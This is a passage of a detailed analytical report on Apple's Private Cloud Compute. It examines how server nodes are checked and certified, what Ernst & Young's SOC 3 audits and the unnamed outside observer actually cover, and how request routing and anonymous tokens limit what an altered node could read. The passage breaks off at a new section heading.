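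## Checks on arrival and the issuing of a node's certificate

A sealed server cannot serve users when it first reaches the data center, because their devices refuse any node without a valid certificate. Apple issues the certificate only after checking the server again. It mentions this revalidation only briefly in its June 2024 post, but gives more detail in the system description in Ernst & Young's 2026 report, where it promises to validate systems "physically, logically and cryptographically". Apple does not define the three words, but in ordinary use they would cover the machine itself, its configuration and the proofs its chip can sign.

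Together the two documents give this sequence:

1. The server arrives and Apple's teams revalidate it, comparing data from independent sources.
2. Staff from three teams hold a ceremony, a scripted procedure that several people carry out together. They begin by confirming that they have an approved version of the toolkit, the software that automates the work.
3. The toolkit runs its controls on every node in the batch. It also asks each node for its software measurements and compares them with the transparency log.
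4. Apple generates a signing request for each node that passes all five validation checks.
5. An offline certificate authority signs the requests, which gives each of these nodes a certificate.
6. The load balancer can now offer the node to user devices. A device validates the node and only then encrypts a request to it.

Apple does not explain how the first step relates to the five checks. The toolkit might repeat the revalidation, or it might only confirm that staff have recorded a pass. The second would be much weaker, since a false database entry would satisfy it. Apple also does not say how long the sequence takes. If a server passes revalidation and then waits three weeks for the next ceremony, it needs protection in the meantime.

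### Comparing the delivered server with its factory record

Apple aims to confirm that a node arrived exactly as it left the factory, but this can apply fully only to hardware, because there are good reasons for software to change. If the factory installs one release in March and the node goes through its ceremony in June, after Apple has logged two newer releases, a node that still matched its factory state would be running old software. Apple avoids this conflict by comparing the software with the log, so the factory record has to serve as the reference for the hardware.

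Firmware in parts outside the main chip, such as a power supply or a network card, can change without any visible sign. Apple does not say in the running text of the system description which reference applies to this firmware.

The comparison is worth little unless the sources are independent, and Apple does not name them. If a data center's equipment database imports its serial numbers from the factory's shipping file, the two will match no matter what machine is delivered, so at least one reading has to come from the machine itself.

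Apple already has a way to check the chip in a customer device. According to Apple's support documentation, the Secure Enclave generates a Silicon Identity Key, and Apple collects the public half during manufacturing and issues a certificate for it. When a customer later activates the device, Apple's servers verify that its Secure Enclave holds the matching private half. If the servers then receive a request for a hardware attestation, they look up the device's activation record and factory certificate, and they issue no attestation if the activation record is missing.

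A similar record for PCC nodes would reveal whether someone had replaced a server's chip in transit, even with a genuine Apple chip of the same model. Apple does not say in the post or the system description that it uses this mechanism for nodes. The record would not reveal a probe soldered next to the original chip, because the chip would still hold the right key.

### Three teams and one toolkit

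Apple commits to a quorum "composed of team members from three separate Apple teams" for every ceremony. In the system description, Apple names several groups that support PCC, including Crypto Services, which manages keys and certificates, and Site Reliability Engineering, which keeps the service running. Apple does not say there which three teams form the quorum or how many people each one sends.

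Like the cross-checking of records, the rule mainly hinders a lone dishonest employee. If each team had a 5 percent chance of sending someone willing to cheat, and the three chances were independent, all three teams would send such a person about once in 8,000 ceremonies. The chances are not independent if Apple itself, willingly or under compulsion, directs all three teams.

The participants can also all make the same ordinary mistake, because they rely on the same toolkit. Apple says that a ceremony may cover thousands of nodes. Five checks on each of 3,000 nodes would produce 15,000 results, which would take staff 250 hours to obtain at one minute each. Automation makes the job feasible and keeps the steps the same each time, but it also means that the three teams mostly supervise a program. If the program wrongly passes a node, all three teams will see the same wrong result.

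The version check at the start of the ceremony is therefore important. An altered toolkit could report that it was the approved version, so something outside the toolkit has to perform the check, such as a separate program that compares the toolkit's cryptographic digest with a stored value. Apple doesn't say how the check is done or who approves a new version.

People can test the toolkit in smaller pieces by running all its controls on one chosen node, or a single control on a single node. The toolkit can also show the full request and response for a control, and list the web addresses it queries so that people can repeat the queries by hand. Apple says verifying the toolkit's behavior requires observing, inspecting and re-performing the controls. Ernst & Young's report for the twelve months to July 2025 contains almost the same account, so the procedure appears to have been stable.

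The web addresses imply that at least some controls look up records on other systems and do not examine the server directly. Repeating such a query by hand would reveal a toolkit that misreports the answer, but it would not reveal a false record, because the database would return the same record to the person as to the program.

Repeating a few queries would also probably miss a toolkit altered to exempt one particular node. If an inspector repeated the controls for 60 randomly chosen nodes out of 3,000, the sample would have a 2 percent chance of including the exempted one. Comparing the toolkit's code with an approved copy would be a better defense against that attack, so the inspector would again be relying mainly on the version check.

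### The five validation checks

Apple says a node must pass all five checks before it receives a certificate. The system description gives this number in its running text but lists the checks in a figure. The 2025 and 2026 reports both give the number as five.

Apple names three requirements for provisioning: chain of custody, authentic and untampered Apple silicon, and a configuration that meets its published policies. It separately mentions the comparison with the transparency log. Apple does not say which checks correspond to which requirements. One requirement might need two checks, or one check might cover two requirements, so a list of checks assembled from other passages could well be wrong.

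The structure of the rule has consequences of its own. Writing the checks on node n as C₁ to C₅, Apple's condition is:

issue(n) only if C₁(n) ∧ C₂(n) ∧ C₃(n) ∧ C₄(n) ∧ C₅(n)

A node that fails any one of the checks gets no certificate, so an attacker who alters a node has to defeat every check that could reveal the change. Even with five checks, though, there may be only one that could reveal it, or none. For example, if four of them concern the chip and its software, an attacker who adds a part elsewhere on the board has to defeat only the fifth.

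A strict rule also rejects some sound nodes. If each check wrongly failed one sound node in a thousand, independently of the others, about 0.5 percent of sound nodes would fail at least one check, or 15 in a batch of 3,000. Staff would then have to decide whether each failure came from a typing error in a record or from tampering, probably while the data center was waiting for capacity. The ability to rerun one control on one node would help them investigate. It would also let them correct a record and try again, which could give an insider a chance to make an altered node look acceptable. Apple does not say in the running text what happens to a node that fails, or who may change a record after a failure.

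The comparison with the transparency log is the only control whose workings Apple explains. It resembles the check that a user's device makes later. A node running altered software could misreport other facts about itself, so it makes sense to establish what software it is running. Apple will update the node, so the user's device has to compare the software with the log again before it sends a request.

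### Signing with an offline authority

Once a node has passed, its public key has to reach Apple's certificate authority, which keeps its private signing key in hardware security modules, devices built to use a key without revealing it. Apple describes these modules as offline, so an intruder on the company's network cannot send them a request over it. Someone has to bring the signing requests to them as part of the ceremony.

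Some of Apple's own data centers include certificate authority facilities, according to the system description, while other nodes are in shared buildings around the world. For some nodes, the signing probably happens far from the server, so the people who authorize it can rely only on the records and the chip's digital evidence.

In general terms, the authority signs a message that contains the node's public key and some identifying data:

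σ = Sign(sk, (pkₙ, d))

Here sk is the authority's private key, pkₙ is the public key of node n, d is the other data in the certificate and σ is the resulting signature. Anyone who has the authority's public key pk can check the certificate by computing Verify(pk, (pkₙ, d), σ).

Apple issues the certificate for keys that derive from the chip's UID, so the certificate is useless on any other server. Only Apple's records tie the certificate to the rest of the machine, by showing that this chip was in that chassis when staff checked it.

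### Why the certificate is the enforcement point

All the earlier checks happen inside Apple, which could in principle ignore their results. Someone might install a rejected server by mistake, or an attacker who controlled the load balancer might add an unapproved machine to the list it gives to users. Without a certificate, such a machine could not collect requests, because each user's device checks for the certificate itself and does not have to trust the load balancer's list.

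On a Mac or an iPhone, a background program called privatecloudcomputed validates the node's attestation and then sends out the user's request. Dittmar and colleagues traced a request to summarize a text in the Notes app and found that another program receives it first and forwards it to privatecloudcomputed only if the local models cannot handle that type of request. They found the same implementation on macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2.

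The device encrypts the content with a request key and then encrypts ("wraps") that key separately for each node it has accepted. A node without a valid certificate receives no wrapped key, so it could not read the encrypted request even if the load balancer delivered all of it. Husain and Nguyen say the device completes its checks before it delivers the key, so it rejects a node before exposing any content to it.

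The following table applies the device's rule to several situations.

| Situation | What the device can establish | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine Apple server never passed a ceremony | It has no valid certificate | The device refuses it |
| Someone copied a certificate to another server | The certificate is valid, but the other chip lacks the private key | The server cannot decrypt the request |
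| A certified node runs unlisted software | The certificate is valid, but the log does not contain the measurement | The device refuses it |
| Someone altered a server before the ceremony and every check missed it | The certificate is valid and the software is listed | The device accepts it |
| Someone altered a certified server without changing its software | The certificate is valid and the software is listed | The device accepts it unless the certificate has expired or Apple has revoked it |

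The user's device does not check every node that may handle a request. PCC can distribute a request across several nodes, and the Security Guide's contents list, as captured by ConductAtlas, includes a page on "transitive trust", in which nodes validate other nodes' attestations "on behalf of a user's device". Software in the data center enforces the rule for those additional nodes. A sound first node should refuse an uncertified neighbor, as a phone would. If an attacker has already taken over the first node, relying on it to check other nodes adds little to the damage, because it already has the decrypted request.

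The rule is also part of Apple's software. Apple makes users responsible for keeping their devices up to date, and an update could change which certificates a device accepts. A user therefore relies on Apple both to issue certificates properly and to supply a device that checks them.

### What the signature leaves out

Apple decides whether to sign using everything it recorded about a server, from the factory images to the results of the five checks. The device verifies the signature by computing Verify(pk, (pkₙ, d), σ), which doesn't use those records. If a technician entered a pass for a server that nobody had inspected, the authority would still produce a valid signature, and the device could not detect the false entry by any calculation.

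Other systems share this weakness, because any signature check relies on the signer's honesty and care. Rezabek and colleagues designed their system to prove that a virtual machine is running on known hardware in a known data center, but they state that they trust the provider to issue certificates correctly.

Apple could narrow the gap somewhat by including a digest of F in each certificate. Any later change to a server's record would then create a mismatch, and an inspector with access to the records could confirm that a certificate was based on a particular file. The phone still could not tell whether the file was accurate. Apple does not describe such a digest in its post or in the text of the system description. The natural place to specify one would be the Security Guide's appendix on the contents and validation of the attestation bundle, the package of evidence a node presents.

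### Detecting a certificate issued outside a ceremony

All of these precautions would fail if someone could use the signing key outside the provisioning ceremony. For example, an insider with access to a hardware security module might sign a certificate for a machine of their own. Apple says the toolkit "includes controls to confirm" that the offline modules have issued no certificates outside the ceremony.

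It does not explain how these controls work. A common approach would be to compare the number of signatures with the number of nodes that passed. Suppose the module counts its signatures on a counter that nobody can lower, and the counter read 12,000 when the last ceremony ended. If it still reads 12,000 when the next one begins, the module has signed nothing in between. If 2,950 nodes then pass, the counter should end at 14,950. A reading of 14,951 would mean the module had signed one more certificate than there were passing nodes.

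The count covers only the modules that the staff examine. Organizations normally keep a backup of an important signing key, and if an insider used a backup module that nobody counted, the totals would still agree. The count would also reveal an unauthorized certificate only at the next ceremony, when it might already have been in use for months. The controls are part of the toolkit, so they are only as reliable as the toolkit and the people running it.

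Public logs address the same problem for website certificates. Browsers such as Apple's Safari require certificate authorities to enter new certificates in these logs, where a website's owner can notice one they never requested. Apple's June 2024 post describes the PCC transparency log as a record of software and does not mention node certificates. If Apple also logged the certificates, outsiders could count them and see when Apple issued them. If devices also refused any certificate missing from the log, a secret certificate would be much harder to use. Outsiders still could not tell which certificates belonged to properly inspected servers.

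### Expiry, revocation, repair and retirement

A certificate records a judgment made on one day, but the server may run for years afterward. Neither the June 2024 post nor the text of the system description gives a certificate's lifetime or a procedure for revoking one. As worded, Apple's commitment to a lifelong chain of custody would cover repair and disposal.

A certificate's lifetime matters most when revocation is slow or absent. If certificates lasted a year, Apple could not revoke them, and staff discovered an altered node after one month, phones would still accept it for another eleven. Apple could immediately disconnect the node, which would be enough if Apple still had the server, but not if the server had been stolen or an attacker also controlled the load balancer.

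*TEE Anchor* (2026) shows what a fuller procedure looks like. The paper proposes that an organization add its own certificate to machines that use the confidential computing features of other manufacturers' chips:

1. An administrator takes the certificate that the chip's manufacturer issued and validates it against the manufacturer's root certificate.
2. The administrator extracts the chip's identifier.
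3. The organization signs a new certificate for that machine and publishes it to anyone who needs to verify the machine.
4. If the organization sells or decommissions the machine, or an attack compromises it, the organization revokes the certificate.
5. Anyone relying on the machine can download the organization's revocation list and check it.

Part of the motivation is speed, because an organization without a certificate of its own has to report a compromised machine to the chip's manufacturer and wait for the manufacturer to act. Apple designs the chip, runs the server and operates the certificate authority, so it has no outside manufacturer to wait for. It would still need a way to stop hundreds of millions of devices from trusting a compromised node, such as a revocation list they download or certificates that expire soon after they are issued.

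If technicians replace a board that carries the main chip, the old certificate does not cover the new chip, so the replacement has to go through a ceremony. Replacing a fan, a cable or a power supply leaves the certified chip in place and its certificate valid, so Apple would check that server again only if an internal rule required it. Apple lists "ongoing verification" within the scope of its audit reports without explaining the term, and it might include such a rule.

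A retired chip keeps its UID and can derive the same keys as before. The user data on its storage is unreadable after a restart, but if the certificate were still valid, someone who recovered the board could have a machine that phones would accept. To receive requests, they would also have to get it onto the load balancer's list, and to read them they would have to defeat the chip's protections. Destroying the chip or revoking the certificate would prevent this, but Apple mentions neither step in the post or in the text of the system description.

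### Schemes in which the buyer does the checking

Businesses that buy computers, like Apple's receiving staff, need to know whether the machine delivered is the one that left the factory. NIST's 2022 practice guide, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34), describes a way to check this. The manufacturer signs a list of the machine's components and ties it to a security chip inside the machine. The buyer checks the delivered machine against that list and can repeat the check while the computer is in use.

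Dell sells a version of this called Secured Component Verification. During assembly, Dell records the identities of a server's components in a certificate, signs it and stores it in the server. After delivery the customer runs Dell's validation software, which takes a new inventory and reports any mismatch.

| Scheme | Reference for the comparison | Who checks the delivered machine | Who relies on the result |
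|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 1800-34 | Component list signed by the manufacturer | The buyer | The buyer |
| Dell Secured Component Verification | Component list signed by Dell | The buyer, with Dell's software | The buyer |
| *TEE Anchor* | Chip certificate signed by its manufacturer | The organization that runs the machine | Anyone who accepts the organization's certificate |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own factory records | Apple's teams, with an outside observer monitoring | The user |

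In the NIST and Dell schemes, the party at risk makes the comparison and sees the result for each component, whereas in PCC the user bears the risk and Apple makes the comparison. *TEE Anchor* is closer to Apple's arrangement, because people who rely on the certificate have to accept that the organization collected the chip's identity in a secure environment.

How much this difference matters depends on the attacker. If someone intercepts a shipment and alters a server, Apple has much the same interest as any buyer in finding the alteration, and its factory images could reveal a silent implant that a component list would miss. The NIST and Dell schemes don't offer strong protection against a dishonest manufacturer either, since the manufacturer signs the list. But a buyer has the machine and can open it, hire an expert or compare it with another unit, while a PCC user has no access to the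 server. Publishing Apple's component lists would not by itself let users repeat the check, because someone would still have to compare the lists with the machines in the data center on their behalf.

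## The third-party observer and the Ernst and Young audits

Apple mentions two outsiders who might check its work on users' behalf: an observer it does not name in its June 2024 post, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examines the provisioning controls.

### What Apple says about the observer

After describing how several of its teams cross-check data, Apple adds that "the process is further monitored by a third-party observer not affiliated with Apple". How much the observer sees depends on what "the process" covers. Apple's paragraph starts with the inventory, images and seal at the factory, then moves to the data center, and only then mentions the observer. The most natural reading is that the observer monitors the revalidation of delivered servers. Apple may have meant everything from the factory onward, but it does not plainly say that the observer monitored any factory work,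 such as photographing circuit boards.

On the narrower reading, the observer could confirm that staff compared a server with its factory record, but not that the record was accurate. The observer would therefore not help against an implant already present in the factory images.

"Monitored" is also vague. It could mean any of the following powers, which differ greatly in value.

| Possible power | What it would add |
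|---|---|
| Watch staff at work | The observer could notice a skipped step or an absent team |
| Read the underlying records | The observer could notice a mismatch that staff ignored |
| Choose servers and have them opened | The observer could compare the hardware with its factory images |
| Block a certificate | The observer could keep a suspect server out of service |
| Publish findings | The observer could warn users if Apple overruled an objection |

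Apple does not say which of these powers the observer has, but its published rule for issuing certificates suggests that the observer cannot block one. The three-team quorum that Apple describes in Ernst & Young's 2026 report includes no outsider, so the teams could issue certificates without the observer present, unless a separate internal rule forbids it.

Apple does not name the observer or report any findings in its June 2024 post, its October 2024 post on research tools or its June 2026 post on Google Cloud. The running text of its system descriptions in the 2025 and 2026 audit reports does not mention an observer. Apple might give more detail elsewhere, for instance on the Security Guide's "Hardware Integrity" page. Without a name, outsiders cannot check whether the observer understands hardware or is still doing the job. The description "not affiliated" rules out an Apple subsidiary,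 but not a contractor that depends on Apple for much of its income.

### Whether Ernst & Young is the observer

The observer and the auditor may be the same firm. In the 2026 system description, Apple says verifying the ceremony toolkit requires "observing, inspecting, and re-performing" its controls. Auditors commonly use all three methods, and an auditor who attended a ceremony to use them would be an observer in the ordinary sense. The timing also fits, since the first audited period began on July 31, 2024, less than two months after Apple's post.

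Apple doesn't say who the observer is, and Ernst & Young doesn't describe itself as the observer in its opinion. The accounting profession's independence rules generally prevent an auditor from operating a client's controls and then giving an opinion on them. Ernst & Young could watch a ceremony as part of its tests, but if Apple needed the observer's approval before issuing certificates, someone else would probably have to give it.

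Apple also wrote in October 2024 that it had given "third-party auditors" early access to its research tools in the weeks after announcing PCC. It did not name the auditors or connect them with the observer. The tools are for studying the node's software, which is a different job from watching staff check servers.

It is not known whether Apple hired one firm or several for all this work, so Ernst & Young's favorable opinion can't be attributed to the observer, and the mention of an observer doesn't establish that there was a second audit.

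### How a SOC 3 examination works

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations created by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A control is a rule or mechanism meant to prevent or detect a particular failure. The requirement that three teams take part in a ceremony is one example.

The examination of PCC has five main parts:

1. Apple's management describes the system, states its commitments and chooses the criteria for judging the controls.
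2. Management asserts in writing that the controls were effective throughout a stated period.
3. Ernst & Young studies the controls and tests whether they worked, using its own judgment about which tests to perform and how many.
4. Ernst & Young gives an opinion with "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence.
5. Apple publishes the opinion, the assertion and the system description. The detailed tests and their results stay unpublished.

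The AICPA's criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Apple chose security, processing integrity and confidentiality, so the opinion gives no assurance under the privacy criteria, even though Apple promotes the service as private. Apple may have left privacy out because the examination covers how servers are provisioned, while the privacy criteria cover how an organization collects, uses and disposes of personal information.

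A SOC 2 report uses the same criteria as a SOC 3 report but is more detailed. According to AICPA & CIMA's *SOC 3*, organizations can distribute SOC 3 reports freely because they contain less detail. Auditors typically produce both reports from the same work and leave the testing tables out of the SOC 3, according to the accounting firm PBMares' *SOC 3 Reports*. A SOC 2 report on PCC may therefore exist, but Apple lists only SOC 3 reports for the service.

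The missing tables matter because an auditor can judge a control effective despite an isolated failure. Suppose one of the three teams missed one ceremony out of thirty, and the auditor decided the lapse was not material. A SOC 2 report would normally list the exception, but someone with only the SOC 3 report would see the word "effective" and not learn about the missed ceremony.

### Four reports covering 21 months

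Apple says it issues the reports quarterly, each for a rolling twelve-month period. Its list of July 20, 2026 contains four.

| Period | Date of the opinion | Months not covered by an earlier report |
|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2024 to July 31, 2025 | February 4, 2026 | 12 |
| November 1, 2024 to October 31, 2025 | Not given in the list | 3 |
| February 1, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | Not given in the list | 3 |
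| May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026 | June 25, 2026 | 3 |

Each report after the first adds only three months, so the four together cover 21 months. A ceremony in June 2025 would fall within all four periods, but one in September 2024 would fall only within the first. Ernst & Young does not say whether it tests the overlapping months again or reuses its earlier work, so the four reports may not be independent tests of the same controls. The audited period began on July 31, 2024, so the reports do not cover any node certifications Apple carried out before then, for example to test the service before launch.

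Ernst & Young signed the first report 188 days after its period ended and the latest one after 56 days. With the early delay, the first opinion that could have reflected a control failure in August 2024 came about eighteen months after that month.

The public may have had to wait even longer. The SOC 3 page is dated July 20, 2026. The guide's *Document revision history* lists new topics on that day and none between October 2024 and then, which suggests that the page first appeared in July 2026. Apple could have given the reports to selected customers and researchers earlier.

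The next report in the series should cover the twelve months to July 31, 2026. It was not on Apple's Swedish list on September 8, 2026, and a regional English list from early September also ended with the April report. Its absence was not yet a sign of trouble, because Ernst & Young would sign it around September 25 if the firm again took 56 days.

### What the opinion covers

In both the earliest and the latest report, Ernst & Young concludes that Apple's controls over the provisioning system "were effective throughout the period" and provided reasonable assurance that Apple met its commitments. Neither opinion contains a reservation about a particular control. An auditor who finds a serious problem can qualify an opinion or give an adverse one, so the clean opinions are some evidence that Ernst & Young found no such problem.

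Its value for each of Apple's 2024 claims depends on what Apple included in the system it asked the firm to examine.

| Claim in the June 2024 post | Closest match in the running text of the 2026 system description |
|---|---|
| Inventory, imaging, seal and tamper switch | None |
| Revalidation at the data center | Controls to confirm that the node arrived as it left the factory |
| Cross-checking by several Apple teams | Staff from three teams at each ceremony |
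| Monitoring by an outside observer | None |
| A certificate for each node | A certificate only after the node passes every check |
| Refusal of nodes without a valid certificate | Apple excludes user devices from the examination |

The opinion is therefore much better evidence for the last steps, at the data center, than for the first ones, at the factory. Apple's list of infrastructure includes data centers but no factory. An auditor could test whether staff compared each server with its factory record without visiting the factory.

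The AICPA's separate SOC for Supply Chain examination covers how organizations produce and distribute goods. It would be a more natural way to test the imaging and sealing, but Apple lists no such report for PCC.

Ernst & Young also gives no opinion on Apple's overall cybersecurity risk management program or on the performance and integrity of its AI services. The first exclusion matters for the hardware because the toolkit looks up records on other systems, although the provisioning audit might cover the controls that protect those records. The latest audited period ended before Apple announced the extension to Google Cloud in June 2026.

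### Shared data centers

At the shared data centers, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide physical security and environmental safeguards, which typically include cooling and fire protection. Ernst & Young states that its work did not cover these companies' services. It did not evaluate whether the controls Apple expects of them exist, are well designed or work.

This matters most after certification, when a guard or a locked door may be the main thing stopping someone from altering a node.

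Apple expects the three companies to follow several rules:

- An authorized person approves access to the data center.
- The company revokes a person's access within 24 hours of deactivating their employee or vendor record.
- Suitable staff review access rights every quarter.
- Electronic locks and cameras cover the entrances to server areas.
- Staff log security incidents, rate their severity and follow them to resolution.

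These rules are sensible for a building but less specific about what happens inside it. Apple lists no rule about who may open a server's case, and none requiring a second person to watch. It cautions that the list is not complete, and it may have stricter rules for the locked areas that contain its own machines. Mistakes could also go unnoticed between reviews. If a technician left the day after a quarterly review and the company forgot to revoke their access, the next scheduled review might not catch the error for three months.

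Once a year, an Apple group that the system description calls AIS obtains and reviews the data center companies' SOC 1 reports, SOC 2 Type 2 reports or both. SOC 1 reports cover controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, although an auditor of a data center company may include physical access. Type 2 means that the auditor tested the controls over a period, rather than only assessing their design on one date.

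Another auditor examines the data center company, Apple reads that auditor's report, and Ernst & Young can check that Apple read it. Even if each party does its job well, Ernst & Young has not tested the locks itself. If the other auditor's report covered a sample of buildings, it might not include the one that holds a particular PCC node.

In their own design, Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center operator as a neutral third party because they assume that attacking a customer's machine would damage the operator's reputation and future business. That is a fairly good reason to trust a company such as Equinix as a whole, but a weaker reason to trust an individual employee, who could take a bribe and keep the money while the company suffered most of the damage.

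Apple does not say how many PCC nodes are in shared buildings, so the exclusion for those buildings could affect a small part of the system or most of it. The exclusion does not apply to Apple's own data centers, but Ernst & Young does not say which of them it visited.

### Determined attackers and the limits on relying on the reports

Both Ernst & Young reports warn, in identical wording, that security controls have inherent limits. They give three examples: flaws that a manufacturer or developer designed into a component, a breakdown of controls at a vendor or business partner, and persistent attackers with the resources for advanced technical methods and sophisticated social engineering. The repetition suggests that the warning is standard language and not a comment on anything the firm found at Apple.

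All three examples are still relevant to PCC. A chip could have an undiscovered flaw, a supplier or data center company could fail to follow its own rules, and Apple's threat model explicitly includes an attacker with great resources and physical access. The audit is most useful against ordinary failures, such as a team no longer attending ceremonies or somebody changing a script without approval, and much less useful against the kind of attacker who worries Apple most.

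Ernst & Young also limits who may use its reports. It addresses them to Apple, Apple for Enterprise customers and members of the Apple Security Research Device Program, which gives selected researchers special iPhones for security work. Owning an iPhone does not by itself place someone in any of these groups.

Other readers may open a report only if they accept a notice at the front. Ernst & Young requires them to agree that they "may not rely on the Report", that the firm owes them no duty and that they give up any claims against it. The notice also forbids them to disclose the report or refer to the firm publicly in connection with it. These terms fit poorly with the AICPA's description of SOC 3 as a report for general use, and with the fact that Apple put the files on a public web page.

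The terms mainly protect Ernst & Young from lawsuits. They do not make its tests less careful, and a reader can still reasonably treat the opinion as evidence. But if the opinion proved wrong and a user's private request leaked, the user would have accepted terms meant to rule out a claim against the auditor.

### What the audits add to Apple's word

Without an audit, the public would have only Apple's statement that it follows its procedures. Unlike outside researchers, Ernst & Young can ask for records, question staff and repeat a control to see whether it gives the same result. Dittmar and colleagues, who are outside researchers, analyzed software on user devices, not the provisioning of servers. Ernst & Young also signs its name to the result, and its business depends on clients and the public believing its opinions.

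The auditor also returns for every new quarter, which gives staff a reason to keep following the rules and to save proof that they did. With a single inspection, a company might prepare carefully and relax afterward. Repeated audits would make it harder for Apple to deceive people deliberately, since employees would have to mislead the auditor each time or persuade the auditor to take part. Deception would still be possible, because Apple commissions the examination, defines the system and supplies many of the records.

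A simple calculation separates what the audits can improve from what they can't. Let c be the probability that staff perform a check properly, and s the probability that a properly performed check catches a particular alteration. The probability of catching the alteration is then:

P = c × s

Suppose regular audits raise c from 80 to 99 percent. If the alteration is easy to see and s is 90 percent, P rises from 72 to about 89 percent. If the alteration is well hidden and s is 5 percent, P rises only from 4 to about 5 percent. These values are invented, but better compliance generally adds little when the check is unlikely to detect the alteration.

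Ernst & Young does not publish how many nodes or ceremonies it tests. Suppose it repeated the checks on 60 randomly chosen nodes and found no errors. If a share q of all nodes had errors, the probability of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − q)^60, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 4.9 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a clean sample from a batch of 3,000 nodes would therefore be compatible with errors in up to about 146 of them.

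This calculation somewhat understates what an audit of an automated process can detect. If a toolkit applies the same code to every node, repeating a few tests can reveal a general programming error, and the auditor can then check that nobody changed the code. This method is less reassuring for a single altered circuit board, because Ernst & Young could repeat every query for that node and get the same clean result.

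An outside laboratory could test the hardware more directly by choosing certified servers at random, opening them and comparing the boards with Apple's design files. It could publish how many it opened and what it found. Neither Apple's public posts on PCC nor Ernst & Young's opinions describe such a test.

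## How request routing limits what an altered server could reveal

Apple accepts that a small, sophisticated hardware attack might get past its factory and data center checks. It therefore has a second defense for when an altered node is already in service with a valid certificate, which is to limit whose requests that node can receive.

In its June 2024 post, Apple says an attacker should not be able to target specific users without attempting "a broad compromise of the entire PCC system", a goal it calls non-targetability. Apple contrasts this with an ordinary cloud service, where every application server holds credentials for the whole user database. Someone who breaks into one can look up any customer, even one who isn't using the service. A PCC node has no such database, so an attacker must wait for the target's requests to arrive, and Apple designed target diffusion to stop anyone from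 steering those requests to a chosen node. The security firm Trail of Bits (2024) noted in *PCC* that nobody had applied the idea to machine learning before, and that it also reduces the harm from hardware that leaks data.

### How a request loses its sender

Apple has to know that a request comes from an eligible device, but not from which one. Dittmar and colleagues and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, reconstructed most of the procedure from Apple's documents and software. Together with Apple's own account, their work gives this sequence:

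1. The device contacts Apple's Identity Service directly and proves that it may use PCC. The service signs a long-lived credential, the Token Granting Token (TGT), for that user and device.
2. The device presents the TGT to a separate Token Granting Service through a relay run by another company. In return it gets a batch of One-Time Tokens (OTTs). Zhou and colleagues found that a device aims to keep about 50 in stock and that they expire after roughly 12 hours.
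3. The device asks the load balancer for nodes. The load balancer sees only metadata, such as what it needs to find the right model, and returns a list of nodes that are likely to be ready.
4. The device checks these nodes, encrypts the request and the TGT so that only they can read them, and attaches an OTT outside the encryption.
5. The relay forwards the package without the device's IP address. A gateway checks the OTT and passes the package to a node.
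6. The node decrypts the request, checks the TGT and replies.

In steps 1 and 2, Apple uses blind signatures, which allow a service to sign a token without seeing it. In simplified form, the device disguises a message m with a random number r, the service signs the disguised version m′, and the device removes the disguise from the signature:

m′ = m · r^e mod N

s′ = (m′)^d mod N

s = s′ · r^(−1) mod N = m^d mod N

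N and e are the service's public key and d is its private key. With the toy values N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2, the service receives 7 and returns 28, which the device converts to 14. Anyone can verify the signature, because 14³ mod 33 is 5. When the device later spends the token, the service receives 5 and 14. Its records contain only 7 and 28, and without r it cannot match the two pairs.

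This hides a user only among the people whose tokens were signed with the same key. If the service secretly used a separate key for one person, every token signed with it would point to that person. Apple does not explain in the post how a device would notice.

The relay hides the IP address. Zhou and colleagues name Cloudflare and Fastly among its operators. The relay uses a variant of Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that Cloudflare says applications use to keep a server from linking a request to its sender or to the same sender's later requests.

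The short list of nodes limits how much an attacker could read by copying traffic inside the data center. If every node could decrypt every request, the attacker would need only one altered node to read all the copied traffic. Apple does not say in the post how many nodes a list contains.

### What one altered node could read

An attacker who could read a node's memory would see the full text of every request the node processed, any attached personal data, and the reply. The attacker would not see the sender's IP address or Apple account, and could not decrypt requests meant only for other nodes.

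The node also receives the TGT, however, and Dittmar and colleagues found that this allows it to group requests. The supposedly random part of each OTT, called the nonce, is a hash of the TGT and a second value, the salt:

OTT nonce = SHA-256(TGT ‖ salt)

A node that has the TGT, the salt and the OTT can confirm that they belong together. If it processes five requests with the same TGT, it can tell that they came from the same device, but not whose device it is. Zhou and colleagues observed that TGTs last for at least several days. Apple reduces the risk by giving all three values only to the node that processes the request, but that doesn't help when the attacker controls that node.

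Dittmar and colleagues also managed to use a single one-time token two to five times. This is weaker evidence against target diffusion because an unmodified device uses each token only once, so the gateway has no repeated token to match.

### The odds for one person

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 nodes, one of them altered, and each device encrypts each request to 50 nodes chosen at random. The altered node is then on the list for 50 out of every 10,000 requests, or 0.5 percent. If one person sends 200 requests, each with a new and independent list, the chance that the altered node could decrypt at least one of them is:

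1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63 percent

The node must also receive the request. If one of the 50 listed nodes processes each request, the altered node processes one request in 10,000, and the chance that it processes at least one of the 200 is about 2 percent. The 63 percent applies to an attacker who can also copy encrypted requests in the data center and send them to the altered node. All these inputs are assumptions, because Apple's post gives neither the size of its fleet nor the length of its lists.

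These odds are poor for an attacker who wants to read a particular message from a particular person, but much better for one who will take whatever arrives. If a million people sent 200 requests each, the altered node would process about 20,000 requests, from nearly as many people. The attacker would read all of them even if target diffusion worked as Apple intended.

Newer features make it less realistic to assume that requests are independent. The Security Guide's contents list, as captured by ConductAtlas, includes a "Multi-Turn Agent" that handles conversations "over a persistent connection". If each conversation stays on one node, a person's 200 requests might amount to 20 conversations of ten requests each. The chance that the altered node could decrypt any of them falls from 63 to about 10 percent, but if it can decrypt one conversation, it could expose all ten requests. The average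 number of exposed requests is one in both cases.

Spreading a request over several nodes could raise the chance that an altered node sees its content. Zhou and colleagues describe a proxy node that receives the request when several nodes take part. If five randomly chosen nodes saw the content of each request, the altered node would be among them 0.05 percent of the time. Over 200 requests, the chance of at least one exposure would rise from 2 percent with a single node to about 10 percent.

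### If the relay is dishonest

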